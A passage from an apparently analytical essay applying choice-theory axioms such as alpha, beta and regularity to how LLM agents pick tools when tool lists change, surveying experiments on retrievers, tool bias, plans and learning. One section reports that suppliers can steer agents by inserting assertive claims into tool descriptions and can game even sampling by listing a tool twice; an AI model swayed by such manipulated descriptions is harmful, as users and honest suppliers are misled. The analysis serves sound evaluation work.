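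In this model, the agent reads a menu S as a nonempty set of options I(S), where I is an interpretation operator. The agent recommends the best option in I(S) according to a fixed strict ranking. I(S) may leave out options in S and include options that are not in S. The only restriction is monotonicity, which means that if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T). For example, an agent may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but if it knows that the first is part of the second, everything it counts as economics must also count as social science.

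Monotonicity allows a tester to infer preferences without seeing I. Suppose the agent recommends y from S and x from a larger menu T that contains S. It must have considered y when it read S, so by monotonicity it also considered y when it read T. Since it recommended x instead, it ranks x above y. Kops and Tsakas's condition, "No Shifted Cycles", requires that chains of such inferences never lead back to their starting point. They prove that a monotone interpretation and a strict ranking can explain the recommendations if and only if this condition holds.

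A tester can establish the preferences that follow from such chains and no others, and the chains often leave pairs of options unranked. An agent could therefore give the recommendations its user wants on every menu even though its underlying ranking differs from the user's. By the same reasoning, an option must belong to I(T), the set of options the agent considered in T, if the agent recommended it from T or from some part of T. The choices cannot establish this for any other option.

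#### Interpretations that only swap labels

A stronger condition, double monotonicity, requires that I(S) ⊆ I(T) if and only if S ⊆ T, so the agent makes no mistakes about which menus contain which. Kops and Tsakas show that such an agent can misread menus only by consistently swapping labels, taking each option for exactly one option and never taking two options for the same one.

In one of their examples, the agent prefers x to y and y to z, but it takes x for y, y for z, and z for x:

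| Menu | What the agent reads | Recommendation | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | {y} | y | no |
| {y} | {z} | z | no |
| {z} | {x} | x | no |
| {x, y} | {y, z} | y | yes |
| {y, z} | {x, z} | x | no |
| {x, z} | {x, y} | x | yes |
| {x, y, z} | {x, y, z} | x | yes |

A user with the same preferences as this agent would still get bad advice, since from {x, y} the agent recommends y. But a tester can use the one-option menus in the table to work out how the agent has swapped the labels, and then use the pairs to work out its ranking. The developer should correct the labels without changing the preferences.

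Kops and Tsakas state three conditions on choices that are meant to identify such agents:

- The agent's recommendations from the three pairs that can be formed from three options are never all different.
- If it recommends x from a small menu and from a large one that contains it, it also recommends x from every menu in between.
- It gives different recommendations for different single-option menus.

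These three conditions are not enough. An agent that returns x from {x}, y from {y}, and z from every other menu made of x, y and z satisfies all three, but swapping labels cannot produce its recommendation of z from {x, y}. It is enough to add that whatever the agent recommends from a menu must also be what it recommends when one of that menu's options is offered alone.

A final condition, idempotence, requires that interpreting a menu a second time change nothing, so I(I(S)) = I(S). An agent that interprets menus by swapping labels can satisfy this only if it leaves every label unchanged. It then reads every menu correctly, and its choices satisfy the weak axiom. Kops and Tsakas also state the converse, but it holds only if the agent's recommendations stay on the menu. An agent that always recommended z, even when the user didn't offer it, would satisfy their version of the axiom.

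#### Why the model does not fit a top-k retriever

Kops and Tsakas suggest that the operator I could represent retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches material before it answers. This works if the retriever uses a fixed cut-off, because enlarging the menu never removes a tool that passed. A top-k retriever violates monotonicity. In the earlier example, c is on the shortlist from {b, c} but not on the shortlist from {a, b, c}.

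No other monotone interpretation can explain that agent's choices either. Under any such interpretation, picking b from {b} and c from {b, c} would mean that the agent ranks c above b, but picking c from {b, c} and b from {a, b, c} would mean that it ranks b above c. If the tester had never offered b alone, there would be no contradiction, because the agent might have preferred b to c and mistaken b for c whenever b appeared without a.

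The model also allows less inconsistency than it seems to. If the agent always picks x when x is the only option, then x is in I({x}), and by monotonicity x is in I(S) for every menu S that contains it. The agent therefore considers everything on the menu, and possibly other options too. If its picks also stay on the menu, each pick is the best option there, so the agent follows an ordinary ranking and the model cannot explain any violation of alpha. Many tool-calling systems require picks to stay on the menu, since they reject any call to an unlisted tool.

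### What to log

A developer who wants to tell unstable preferences from partial sight should record the full menu, the shortlist and the pick at every decision. For the top-two agent, two entries are enough to show why:

| Full menu | Shortlist | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | {a, b} | b |
| {b, c} | {b, c} | c |

If the developer draws arrows from each pick to everything else on the full menu, b beats c in the first entry and c beats b in the second, which is a cycle, so the agent fails the strong axiom. If the developer draws arrows only to the rest of the shortlist, b beats a and c beats b, which fits the ranking c, b, a. The model's preferences are stable, and retraining it would not remove the reversal. The developer should either change the filter or accept the reversals to keep the prompt short.

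If the shortlist in the first entry had been {a, b, c}, the cycle would have remained, but the retriever could not have caused it, because the model would have seen c both times and rejected it once. The full menu is needed too. With only the shortlists and picks, a reader would see stable preferences but could not tell that the agent had passed over c because the model never saw it.

The developer can use the same arrows to test the retriever, drawing them from every shortlisted tool to every tool the retriever left out. If the arrows form no cycle, one fixed ranking explains all the shortlists. *Choosing the two finalists* (Eliaz, Richter and Rubinstein, 2011) gives conditions for recognising a chooser that always selects the top two, and distinguishes it from one that selects the best and the worst, or the best by each of two rankings.

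Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye tracking or records from online shops as evidence of what people considered. An agent's log is better evidence in one respect, because it can contain the exact text that reached the model. Developers should log that text as well as the retriever's output, because other software may shorten the list afterwards. But a model may still fail to consider a tool that is in its prompt. It may also distinguish less well between tools when the list is long, as the chooser in Tyson's example does despite seeing every option. A cycle among the shortlists therefore doesn't prove that the model's preferences changed, and the developer should repeat the disputed comparisons with only two tools in the prompt.

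The log should also include calls to tools that were not on the menu, even if the software blocked them, since these are the clearest sign of a misread menu. The developer can also check for misreading by offering each tool alone, which takes only twenty calls for twenty tools. This test works only if the developer requires a tool call, because an agent that may also answer without a tool is choosing between two options.

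## Which tool an agent picks when the tool list changes

An agent's tool list changes whenever a developer connects a new service or retires an old one. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how language models respond, but most count wrong picks or uneven picks, and neither count tests alpha.

### How a tool reaches the model

*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent usually selects and uses tools. The agent splits the user's request into subtasks. For each one, a retriever searches a registry of tools and copies the details of the best matches into the model's prompt. The model writes a call that names one tool and fills in its arguments. Software runs the call and returns the output, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

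The main tool-calling protocols give the model only each tool's name, description and list of arguments, as Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. The model has no information about a tool's speed, price or reliability unless the supplier includes it in the description.

Tool registries can be long. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) mentions an agent for fixing software issues that has about 1,200 tools. Even 100 tools, at roughly 200 tokens per description, would fill 20,000 tokens of the prompt, according to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026). A system may therefore show the model only a shortlist, which can violate alpha by itself, as the top-two agent showed. Many of the experiments below avoid this complication by fixing the list that the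 model sees.

### New tools and old tools

Suppose the support assistant picks the database query when its only other tool is the web search, and a developer then adds the code runner. The assistant satisfies alpha if it still picks the query or if it switches to the code runner. Switching to the code runner satisfies alpha even if it is a bad mistake because the code runner cannot reach the order data, since a ranking with the code runner on top explains both picks. Only a switch to search violates alpha, since both search and the query were available each time.

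Accuracy can therefore fall without any violation or rise because of one. If the assistant had wrongly picked search at first, and adding the code runner made it switch to the query, the switch would have corrected its mistake but violated alpha.

Several tests do not separate these cases. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calls any change of pick after tools are added "distraction", whether the agent switches to a new tool or to another old one. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds a flawed near-copy of the right tool, such as one whose description shows that it returns stale data, and counts how often the agent picks the copy. This tests careful reading well, but picking the copy does not violate alpha.

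*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that routing between unchanged tools can shift after the tool list is updated. Its sample code flags any existing tool whose score moves by more than 0.05 when a decoy joins the list. If the scores are probabilities, this flags some agents that still pick the existing tools in the same ratios. For example, if a decoy takes 10% of the picks and those ratios stay the same, a tool picked 80% of the time falls to 72%, a drop of 0.08.

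A small experiment can separate the two kinds of switch:

1. Choose a request and a few old tools, and put them in the prompt directly, without a retriever.
2. Run the old list in two separate batches of 200 calls, using every order of the old tools equally often.
3. Run another 200 calls with the new tool at the end of the list, so that the old tools keep their positions.
4. Compare each old tool's share of all calls before and after. A rise clearly larger than the difference between the first two batches violates regularity.

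The table shows two invented agents that start with the same shares. The query is the right tool.

| | Search | Query | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, old list | 30% | 70% | |
| First agent, new list | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Second agent, new list | 45% | 52% | 3% |

The first agent loses half its accuracy but satisfies regularity. The second loses only 18 points, but it picks search 15 points more often after the addition of a tool it hardly uses. With 200 calls per list, the standard error of that increase is about five points.

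The tester should include the calls that went to the new tool in the comparison, because dropping them can make an agent seem to have moved towards search when it has not. Among the first agent's remaining calls, the query's share falls from 70% to 58%, but this may be because the code runner replaced a larger share of the query calls than of the search calls.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one call per list is enough, and any switch from one old tool to another violates alpha. But Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) point out in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, so the tester should still run the old list more than once. The Jev study, by Rajput and colleagues, used much the same design with labels instead of tools. On bank messages for which Jev had treated both original labels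 as plausible, its top choice changed 14 to 16% of the time after the researchers added a label that was not a paraphrase.

### Adding related tools

To measure accuracy, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor took 200 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model writes the correct call. They added tools that resembled the right one, raising the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. For example, for a question about the most points scored in one basketball game, they added a tool that looks up the most points in a career.

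All nine models became less accurate with the longer lists. Qwen2.5-72B lost 1 percentage point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2.5, and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lost 7.5. In 23 to 56% of the failures that the longer lists caused, the model called the wrong function. For example, when asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one agent called a function that returns the whole table instead of one that accepts the team's name. The results do not show how many of the wrong choices were new tools, but probably most were, since the original lists contained few plausible alternatives.

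In another 23 to 71% of failures, the model picked the right function but gave it the wrong arguments. This violates alpha if the options are complete calls, because the agent switched between two calls that were both available before, but not if the options are tools, because it picked the same tool. Longer lists also led models to correct a few of their earlier mistakes, and those corrections violate alpha too if the correct call was possible before. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute the corrections to the randomness of generation. Running the models again on the original lists would show how much of either change is due to chance.

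Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared how different changes to its tools affected the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B in 300 tasks. Stale examples and marketing language in the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, renamed or reordered arguments lowered it by 0.7, and one extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7. Every task began with a single tool, so the model could switch only to the new one, and the experiment could not have detected a switch between old tools.

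When they made all the changes together, the model failed 22 tasks that it had previously solved. In 20 of these its call was invalid or incomplete, and in the other two it gave a wrong argument value. They conclude that the extra tool confuses the model about which tool to use, but these counts suggest that it more often disrupted the call than led the model to choose the extra tool. On a different benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points with three extra tools.

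### Longer and shorter lists

Repantis and colleagues, at Meta, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests and a registry of 370 functions. A keyword-based retriever ranked the functions, and the model had to pick one from the top of that ranking. One method always showed the model the top five functions. The other used a small program, trained by reinforcement learning, to set the number shown for each request, which averaged 2.2.

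| | Five tools | Adaptive list |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool on the list | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Model picks it when it is there | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Both | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Shorter lists probably help the model choose somewhat, but by less than the six-point gap between 87.1% with the fixed list and 93.1% with the adaptive list, which the paper presents as evidence. The two percentages cover different requests, because the fixed list contains the right tool for more of the hard ones. With the adaptive list's mix of easy and harder requests, the fixed list's 87.1% would have been about 89.6%. For the 78 requests where the retriever ranked the right tool first, both methods always showed it. Claude then picked it 94.9% of the time from the fixed list of five tools and 96.2% from the adaptive list, a difference of one request.

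These data could also test alpha. The shorter list is always the top part of the longer one, with the tools in the same order, and Claude ran at temperature 0. If it picked one of the top two functions from a list of five and the other from a list of those two alone, it violated alpha. The published results, however, show only whether each pick was right.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, went further and showed the model only the next tool it needed. They wrote a contract for each of 100 simulated tools, listing the information the tool requires and the information it produces. Updating a calendar event requires the event's ID, for example, and searching the calendar produces that ID. A program then finds the shortest chain of tools that leads from what the agent knows to what the user wants. Four models attempted 102 tasks with each kind of list.

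| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All tools whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All tools on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Next tool on the shortest chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

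This study also measures accuracy, but the fourth row is relevant to alpha. The correct next tool always has its inputs available, so it is on that shorter list. An agent that satisfies alpha and picks the correct tool from all 100 must also pick it from the shorter list. Yet models completed only 65% of tasks with the shorter list, compared with 83% with all 100 tools.

This is not strong evidence of violations, because agents could complete tasks despite wrong picks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task with the full list while making 1.10 wrong calls per task. The simulation apparently returns a stored result even when a tool's inputs are missing, so an agent could skip a step and still succeed. The shorter list removes that shortcut. Comparing only the first pick in each task would show whether agents violate consistency, because at that point the agent has the same information with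 either list, and one list contains the other.

A model can attend to the right tool in a long list and still pick the wrong one. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested three small open models, which picked the wrong function in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of those failures, the model paid more attention to the right tool's description than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. Artificially strengthening that attention corrected 91% of the failures, but this requires knowing the right tool in advance. A version without that requirement raised accuracy in naming the function from 78.0% to 89.9%. When Chen gave the model that version's recommendation as a hint and scored complete calls, including arguments, the gain was only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

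Another of Chen's experiments comes close to counting switches between old tools. Repeating the right tool's description in the prompt corrected about 33 failures but turned about 29 correct picks into wrong ones. In those cases, the model switched from the right tool to another old one even though the only addition was a copy of the right tool. But moving the right tool to the top of the list, without adding anything, also turned about 36 correct picks into wrong ones, so the violations may only reflect sensitivity to how the prompt is arranged.

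None of these experiments tested the strongest models now available. Better models generally lose less accuracy. With all 100 tools on the list, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task in Babu and Iyer's test, while the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. Current frontier models therefore probably have lower error rates than those above, but accuracy does not measure how often they switch between old tools.

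### Favouritism among equivalent tools

Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias, meaning uneven use of tools that can all do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five equivalent tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

Bias here is the share of calls that would have to go to other tools to make usage even. With five tools, it can be at most 80%. Across seven models, it ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same measure for positions in the list ranged from 17% for Qwen3 235B to 50% for DeepSeek. Models relied more on position when they didn't clearly favour one tool.

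An agent can be biased toward one tool and still choose consistently. If it uses the same weather service whenever that service is available, and the same second choice otherwise, it has the maximum bias but satisfies alpha on every menu. An agent that picks at random shows no bias, but its picks usually fit no ranking.

Faghih and colleagues give an example of strong bias without any visible inconsistency. They offered models two copies of one tool, edited the description of one copy, and tried both orders. When the added text called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the unedited copy in 10.5%. When the added text said the tool was actively maintained, the figures were 79.7% and 18.6%.

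They then compared nine kinds of edit and the original description in pairs, pooling the results of ten models. All 45 pairs fit a single ranking. A combination of edits comes first, followed by the assertive sentence, the maintenance claim, a usage example, a mention of a famous name, a longer text, a numerical claim, a professional tone, a casual tone and finally the original. Some of the margins are tiny, and pooling can hide disagreements between models. Still, 45 random comparisons would almost always contain a cycle. A supplier can exploit this preference because it is so regular.

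A tool's position in the list can affect an agent's choice as much as the wording of its description. When the two descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. Adding a tool at the top of the list may therefore change which of the other tools the agent picks, just by moving them down.

A tool's name affects which tool an agent picks less than its description does, at least for general-purpose models. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the descriptions and argument details, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls moved to a different tool. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less predictable effect. Familiarity from training also affects the choice. After they trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool, the tool's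 share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

Narrow training can make an agent rely much more on tool names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of simulated tools and then changed them. They renamed some, gave others random names, and in the hardest test kept a familiar name but rewrote the description to forbid using the tool. A model trained by imitating correct examples scored 50.4 points lower on that test than on unchanged tools. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, depended less on names. Including altered examples in the imitation training cut the drop to 4.1 points.

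These results measure accuracy. If only a tool's name changes, the agent has the same options as before, so a different pick shows that the agent responds to labels, but not whether its choices satisfy alpha. If the tool's description now forbids its use, a different option has replaced the old one.

### Equivalent tools as a test of beta

Equivalent tools are the natural test case for beta. If an agent accepts two weather services as equals, but accepts only one of them after a third is added to the tool list, it violates beta.

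Single picks cannot show this, but Blankenstein and colleagues also built a filter that returns a set of tools. It gives Qwen3-14B eight tools and asks it to list every one that can handle the request. In 300 cases, exactly two tools were suitable. In these cases, the filter never listed an unsuitable tool, but it listed both suitable ones only 54% of the time. The figures imply that it listed exactly one suitable tool in each of the other 137 cases.

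That is one of the two results needed to show a beta violation. To complete the test, a developer would give the filter only the two suitable tools. If it accepts both, then it rejects one of two equally good tools only when the six unsuitable ones are present, which violates beta. If it again accepts only one, it wrongly rejects the other but satisfies beta.

When an agent returns only one tool, repeated runs can help, but regularity is too weak a condition. Suppose an agent uses two tools equally often, and after a third is added the shares are 45%, 5% and 50%. Regularity holds because neither original share has risen, yet the ratio between two tools that seemed equal has gone from 1:1 to 9:1. Either the third tool changed how the agent compares the first two, or the agent was never indifferent and its even split came from a mixture of opposing preferences.

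Blankenstein and colleagues ran part of this experiment with Qwen3 235B, using subsets of two, three and four tools drawn from five sentiment-detection tools. They found that bias depended more on which tools were on the list than on how many there were. That alone does not show inconsistency, because an agent that obeys Luce's ratio condition with weights of 4, 4 and 1 would split evenly between the first two tools but 80 to 20 between the first and the third. A test needs each tool's share on each subset to check whether any ratio changed.

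An agent can have a good reason to start preferring one of two tools it had treated as equal when a new tool is added. The new tool may work together with only one of them, or its description may reveal a difference between them that the agent had missed. If neither applies, violating expansion consistency is a fault. The user may never notice, since the favoured tool does the job just as well, but the other tool's supplier loses calls. The user is worse off only if the favoured tool is slower or more expensive than the agent could tell, or if it goes down after the agent has come to depend on it.

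### Remedies

Shorter adaptive lists save tokens and probably make the model's choice a little easier, but in the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they dropped the right tool often enough to cancel the benefit. They suit systems with a reliable retriever. When Repantis and colleagues used a keyword retriever on a benchmark whose tool descriptions shared few words with the requests, their program learned to show about 81 of 100 tools. An adaptive list also doesn't guarantee alpha, because its length depends on the scores of the available tools.

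Showing only the next needed tool removes the model's choice. With one tool on the list, the model cannot make a menu reversal, and the agent's consistency depends on the program that builds the chain. The agent also cannot delete a file or send an email before that step is due. Babu and Iyer report that this cut token use by about 90%, but their tests used contracts written for the purpose and simulated outputs that never failed. They acknowledge that a wrong contract could hide the tool the agent needs, and suggest adding a few fallback tools when a call fails or no chain exists. The method also requires developers to state the goal as a list of required facts, which is not possible for many open-ended requests.

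To reduce bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a small model list the tools that can handle the request and that software then pick one of them at random, with equal probability. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut bias between tools from 34% to 11% and bias between positions from 42% to 8%. Some bias remains because the small model sometimes omits a suitable tool.

If the filter judged each tool separately, the accepted sets would satisfy alpha and beta, and the picks would then satisfy regularity, as Caliari and Petri proved. The filter in this experiment processes all the candidates together, so whether it accepts one tool may depend on the others. Sampling evenly among the accepted tools also ignores quality. If two translation services can both handle a request but one costs ten times as much, a user would want the agent to pick the cheaper one. A developer could rank the accepted tools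 by measured cost and reliability and sample only among those tied for the top rank.

Sampling evenly also rewards suppliers for listing the same tool twice. If five suppliers each list one equivalent tool, each gets 20% of the calls. If one supplier registers its tool again under a second name, its share rises to 33% and the others fall to about 17% each. Tests of alpha, beta and regularity would not detect this, because the sampler still gives every entry on the list an equal chance. The developer could sample a supplier first and then one of its tools, but a supplier could get around this by opening a second account.

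## Plans: why removing one tool changes the value of another

An agent often calls a tool because of what the call will let it do next. Removing one tool can therefore change the agent's first call, even if the agent ranks every complete plan as before.

### The refundable ticket

Suppose a booking assistant can buy one of two tickets for a trip. The trip is worth 210 to the user but has an even chance of falling through. The refundable ticket costs 120 and the fixed ticket costs 100. The assistant also has a cancel tool, which recovers the full price of a refundable ticket.

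With the cancel tool, the refundable ticket gains the user 90 if the trip goes ahead and costs nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth 45 on average. The fixed ticket is worth 210/2 − 100 = 5. Without the cancel tool, the refundable ticket is worth 105 − 120 = −15, and the fixed ticket is still worth 5.

| Plan | Tools needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy refundable, cancel if the trip falls through | refundable ticket, cancel | 45 |
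| Buy fixed | fixed ticket | 5 |
| Buy nothing | none | 0 |
| Buy refundable, keep it whatever happens | refundable ticket | −15 |

The assistant buys the refundable ticket when it has all three tools and the fixed ticket when a developer removes the cancel tool, although both tickets remain on offer. As a choice among tools, this is a menu reversal and violates alpha. As a choice among plans, it is consistent, because the assistant's original plan is no longer possible and it picks the best of those that remain. An assistant that bought the refundable ticket both times would satisfy alpha over tools, but without the cancel tool it would leave its user 20 worse off on average. (All this sets aside anything the removal might reveal about the wishes of the assistant's principal, the person it acts for.)

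### From tool sets to plan menus

Let U(π) be the set of tools that a plan π might call, including any it calls only if something goes wrong. The plan menu for a tool set T is then

M(T) = {π : U(π) ⊆ T}.

Removing a tool deletes every plan that might call it and adds none. With twenty tools and plans of one to five calls, removing one tool deletes 22% of the possible sequences.

Removing tools cannot produce every possible menu of plans. Any tool set that lets the assistant buy a refundable ticket and cancel it also lets it keep the ticket, so no removal leaves only the first two plans in the table. An evaluator who varies only the tools may therefore never observe choices from all the pairs and triples of plans, and without those choices alpha does not guarantee a ranking. The strong axiom still applies when some menus are missing. In the ticket example, every arrow from a chosen plan to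 a rejected one points down the table, so there is no cycle and the axiom holds.

Suppose the agent returns one plan from each plan menu. Alpha over plans then implies alpha over tools if every removal that leaves the first tool in the chosen plan also leaves the plan's other tools. After such a removal, the whole plan is still on the menu, so alpha over plans requires the agent to choose it again, and the first call stays the same. Plans with a single call always meet this condition. The refundable plan fails it, because the developer can remove its second tool and leave its first.

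The first call can also stay the same when the condition fails. If the assistant could still cancel by phone for a fee of 20, the refundable ticket would be worth 35 without the cancel tool, and the assistant would still buy it. It would switch to the fixed ticket only if the fee exceeded 80. Removing tools never raises the value of the best plan that starts with a given tool. The first call can therefore switch from one tool to another only if the first tool's best plan loses at least as much value as its original lead over the other's. With no phone option, removing the cancel tool lowers the refundable ticket's value by 60, which is more than its original lead of 40.

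An evaluator can use this to separate the two kinds of violation. Suppose the evaluator removes a tool that the chosen plan does not need. If the agent then starts with a different one of the remaining tools, it violates alpha over plans as well. But a log of calls does not always show which tools a plan needs. In half of all runs the trip goes ahead and the assistant never calls the cancel tool, so the tool looks unnecessary. The evaluator should also run the task in a case where the trip does not go ahead.

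### Learning when actions come and go

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, or state. The simplest version with changing menus is the sleeping bandit, in which some actions are unavailable in each round and no action affects later rounds. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) gives the example of a recommender whose products can be out of stock. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) studies a harder case in which an adversary chooses both the available actions and their losses. If the average rewards are fixed and known, the best policy takes the available action with the highest average, and this policy satisfies alpha.

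Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, extended this to actions with later consequences. In their model, chance determines the available actions at each visit to a state, with probabilities that depend only on the state. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the expected value of the best action available there. The current menu does not appear in the formula, because it carries no information about later menus. An action's value is therefore the same whatever else is on offer, and Boutilier and colleagues prove that some fixed ordering of the actions in each state is optimal. Within a state, an agent that follows this ordering satisfies alpha.

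The best ordering still depends on how often actions will be available later. In the paper's example, an agent in one state can stay or go, and either choice gives a reward of 1/2. Going leads to a second state, where the action Up gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p. The other action, Down, gives no reward, and both actions lead back to the first state. Going is better than staying only if p is above 1/2. An agent that assumes Up is always available goes every time, and when p is 0.1 it averages 0.3 per step instead of the 0.5 it would get by staying.

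The same reasoning applies to the tickets. If the cancel tool will be available with probability q when the assistant needs it, the refundable ticket is worth −15 + 60q, which beats the fixed ticket when q is above 1/3. An assistant that learned its values while the tool was available 90% of the time would value the refundable ticket at 39. If the tool is missing today because of a brief outage, buying the refundable ticket is still right. If a developer has retired the tool for good, an assistant still using the learned value will buy the refundable ticket and lose 15 on average. A learned value includes a forecast of future menus that can go out of date.

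Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2022), in *Know Your Action Set*, assume the opposite, that the menu stays fixed throughout a task. An agent hanging a picture should then pick up a nail only if it also has a hammer. They tested this in a grid world where each task gave the agent five standard skills and two of four special ones. Two of the special skills could dig through lava and open a shortcut, but the agent had to step into the lava before digging. Agents that were not given the list of skills as input always took the long, safe route.

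One of those agents gave each action a score that did not depend on which other actions were available, and blocked the unavailable ones. With a softmax over the remaining scores, such an agent satisfies even Luce's ratio condition in every state, yet it earned less reward than agents that took the available actions into account. Scoring options separately works well for labelling a bank customer's message, but poorly for deciding whether to pick up a nail, because the nail's value depends on whether a hammer is available. Jain and colleagues' own method scores the available actions jointly, so having a hammer available can raise the nail's score.

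A developer can also make the menu part of the state. Choosing a different first action when the menu changes is then just choosing a different action in a different state. With twenty tools, this could multiply the number of states by about a million.

Learning can also go wrong when actions are missing. Boutilier and colleagues adapted Q-learning, which repeatedly updates an action's estimated value using the best value available at the next step. They prove that their version converges when the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can fail when the estimates share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In the paper's two-state example, every reward is zero, but an estimate falls towards minus infinity if the agent repeatedly learns from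 one transition after which an action is missing. Ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't account for the missing action, settles on −4 when the correct value is 0. Chandak and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly. This method converges under standard assumptions, though possibly to a policy that is only locally optimal.

### Agents with larger and smaller toolsets

Recent experiments with language models show how much plans depend on the toolset, but they measure success or whole sequences of calls, not reversals in which tool is called first. In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete travel-planning tasks as cheaply as possible. Some tools performed one step, and composite tools performed several consecutive steps. If there is a tool for each single step and for each run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task has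 15 possible plans, and removing the tool that combines the first two steps eliminates four of them.

Qian and colleagues measured how much the cheapest plan changed when tools became unavailable during a task, on a scale from 0 (the same sequence of calls) to 1 (completely different). It changed by 0.54 on average when they banned tools in response to the agent's earlier actions, and by 0.21 when they removed composite tools. Even a perfect planner would therefore have changed much of its plan. Some of that change is unavoidable because an agent can't call a missing tool.

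*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. It blocked some tools, which ruled out every plan that needed them, but always left at least one working plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% with one plan left, and 11.4% when that plan was the longest. Failing to find the remaining plan need not violate alpha, because the agent's preferred plan may have been among those blocked. The test also replaced the blocked tools with others that failed or did something different, so the menu did not only shrink.

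Some tools depend on one another less than the ticket and the cancel tool do. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) gave two models 25 software faults to repair and varied their access to system logs, the developers' chat and an issue tracker. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired eight faults with all three sources, nine with only the logs and six with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired nine, nine and five. Another model judged whether each call to a source had helped. For GPT-5.3-Codex, helpful calls to the logs outnumbered unhelpful ones by 25 with all three sources and by 29 with only the logs. For Gemini, the margins were 5 and 3. The usefulness of the logs therefore seems to have depended little on the other two sources, though differences of a few faults out of 25 could be due to chance.

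When a toolset grows, an agent may keep acting on values it learned with the old one. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, gave three tools for examining images to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained with five tools for searching and reading text. On 100 visual search tasks, the agent made about 8% of its calls to the new tools, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such specialised training. Sticking to old tools satisfies alpha but can waste the new ones. The agent's success rate on visual tasks rose from 7.5% to 16.6% with the new tools, and to 28.8% after further training taught it to use them at points where it had gone wrong.

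An evaluator could test alpha over plans directly by adding tools that no good plan needs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes 1,500 tasks with two to ten irrelevant tools added. Every original plan remains possible, so the evaluator could compare the plans an agent produces with and without the extra tools.

### Plans the agent writes itself

Many agents choose among plans they wrote themselves. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a model may generate several candidate plans and select one by voting, scoring or verification. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses one prompt to request exactly three candidates for a model's next one to three actions, and a second to request a score from 0 to 10 for each. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the agent decides how many plans to write, up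 to four. It wrote an average of 3.35 over 15,598 episodes, with averages ranging from 3.18 on simulated household tasks to 3.88 on web tasks.

The agent's actual menu is then the list of plans it wrote, which may be much shorter than M(T). Qian and colleagues call the share of possible plans that a model lists its coverage. Models with higher coverage found the cheapest plan more often, and coverage fell as tasks got longer. Removing composite tools affected performance less consistently than the other disruptions did. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the removal leaving fewer plans, which are easier to list.

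An agent that lists too few plans can violate consistency even if it ranks plans perfectly, just as a retriever's shortlist can cause violations. Suppose an agent writes down two of three possible plans at random and picks the better one. It picks the best plan in two-thirds of runs and the second-best in one-third. If a developer removes a tool that only the worst plan needs, the agent always writes down the other two and picks the best. Putting the tool back raises the second-best plan's probability from zero to one-third, which violates regularity.

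An evaluator who wants to test the ranking must therefore fix the list of plans from outside:

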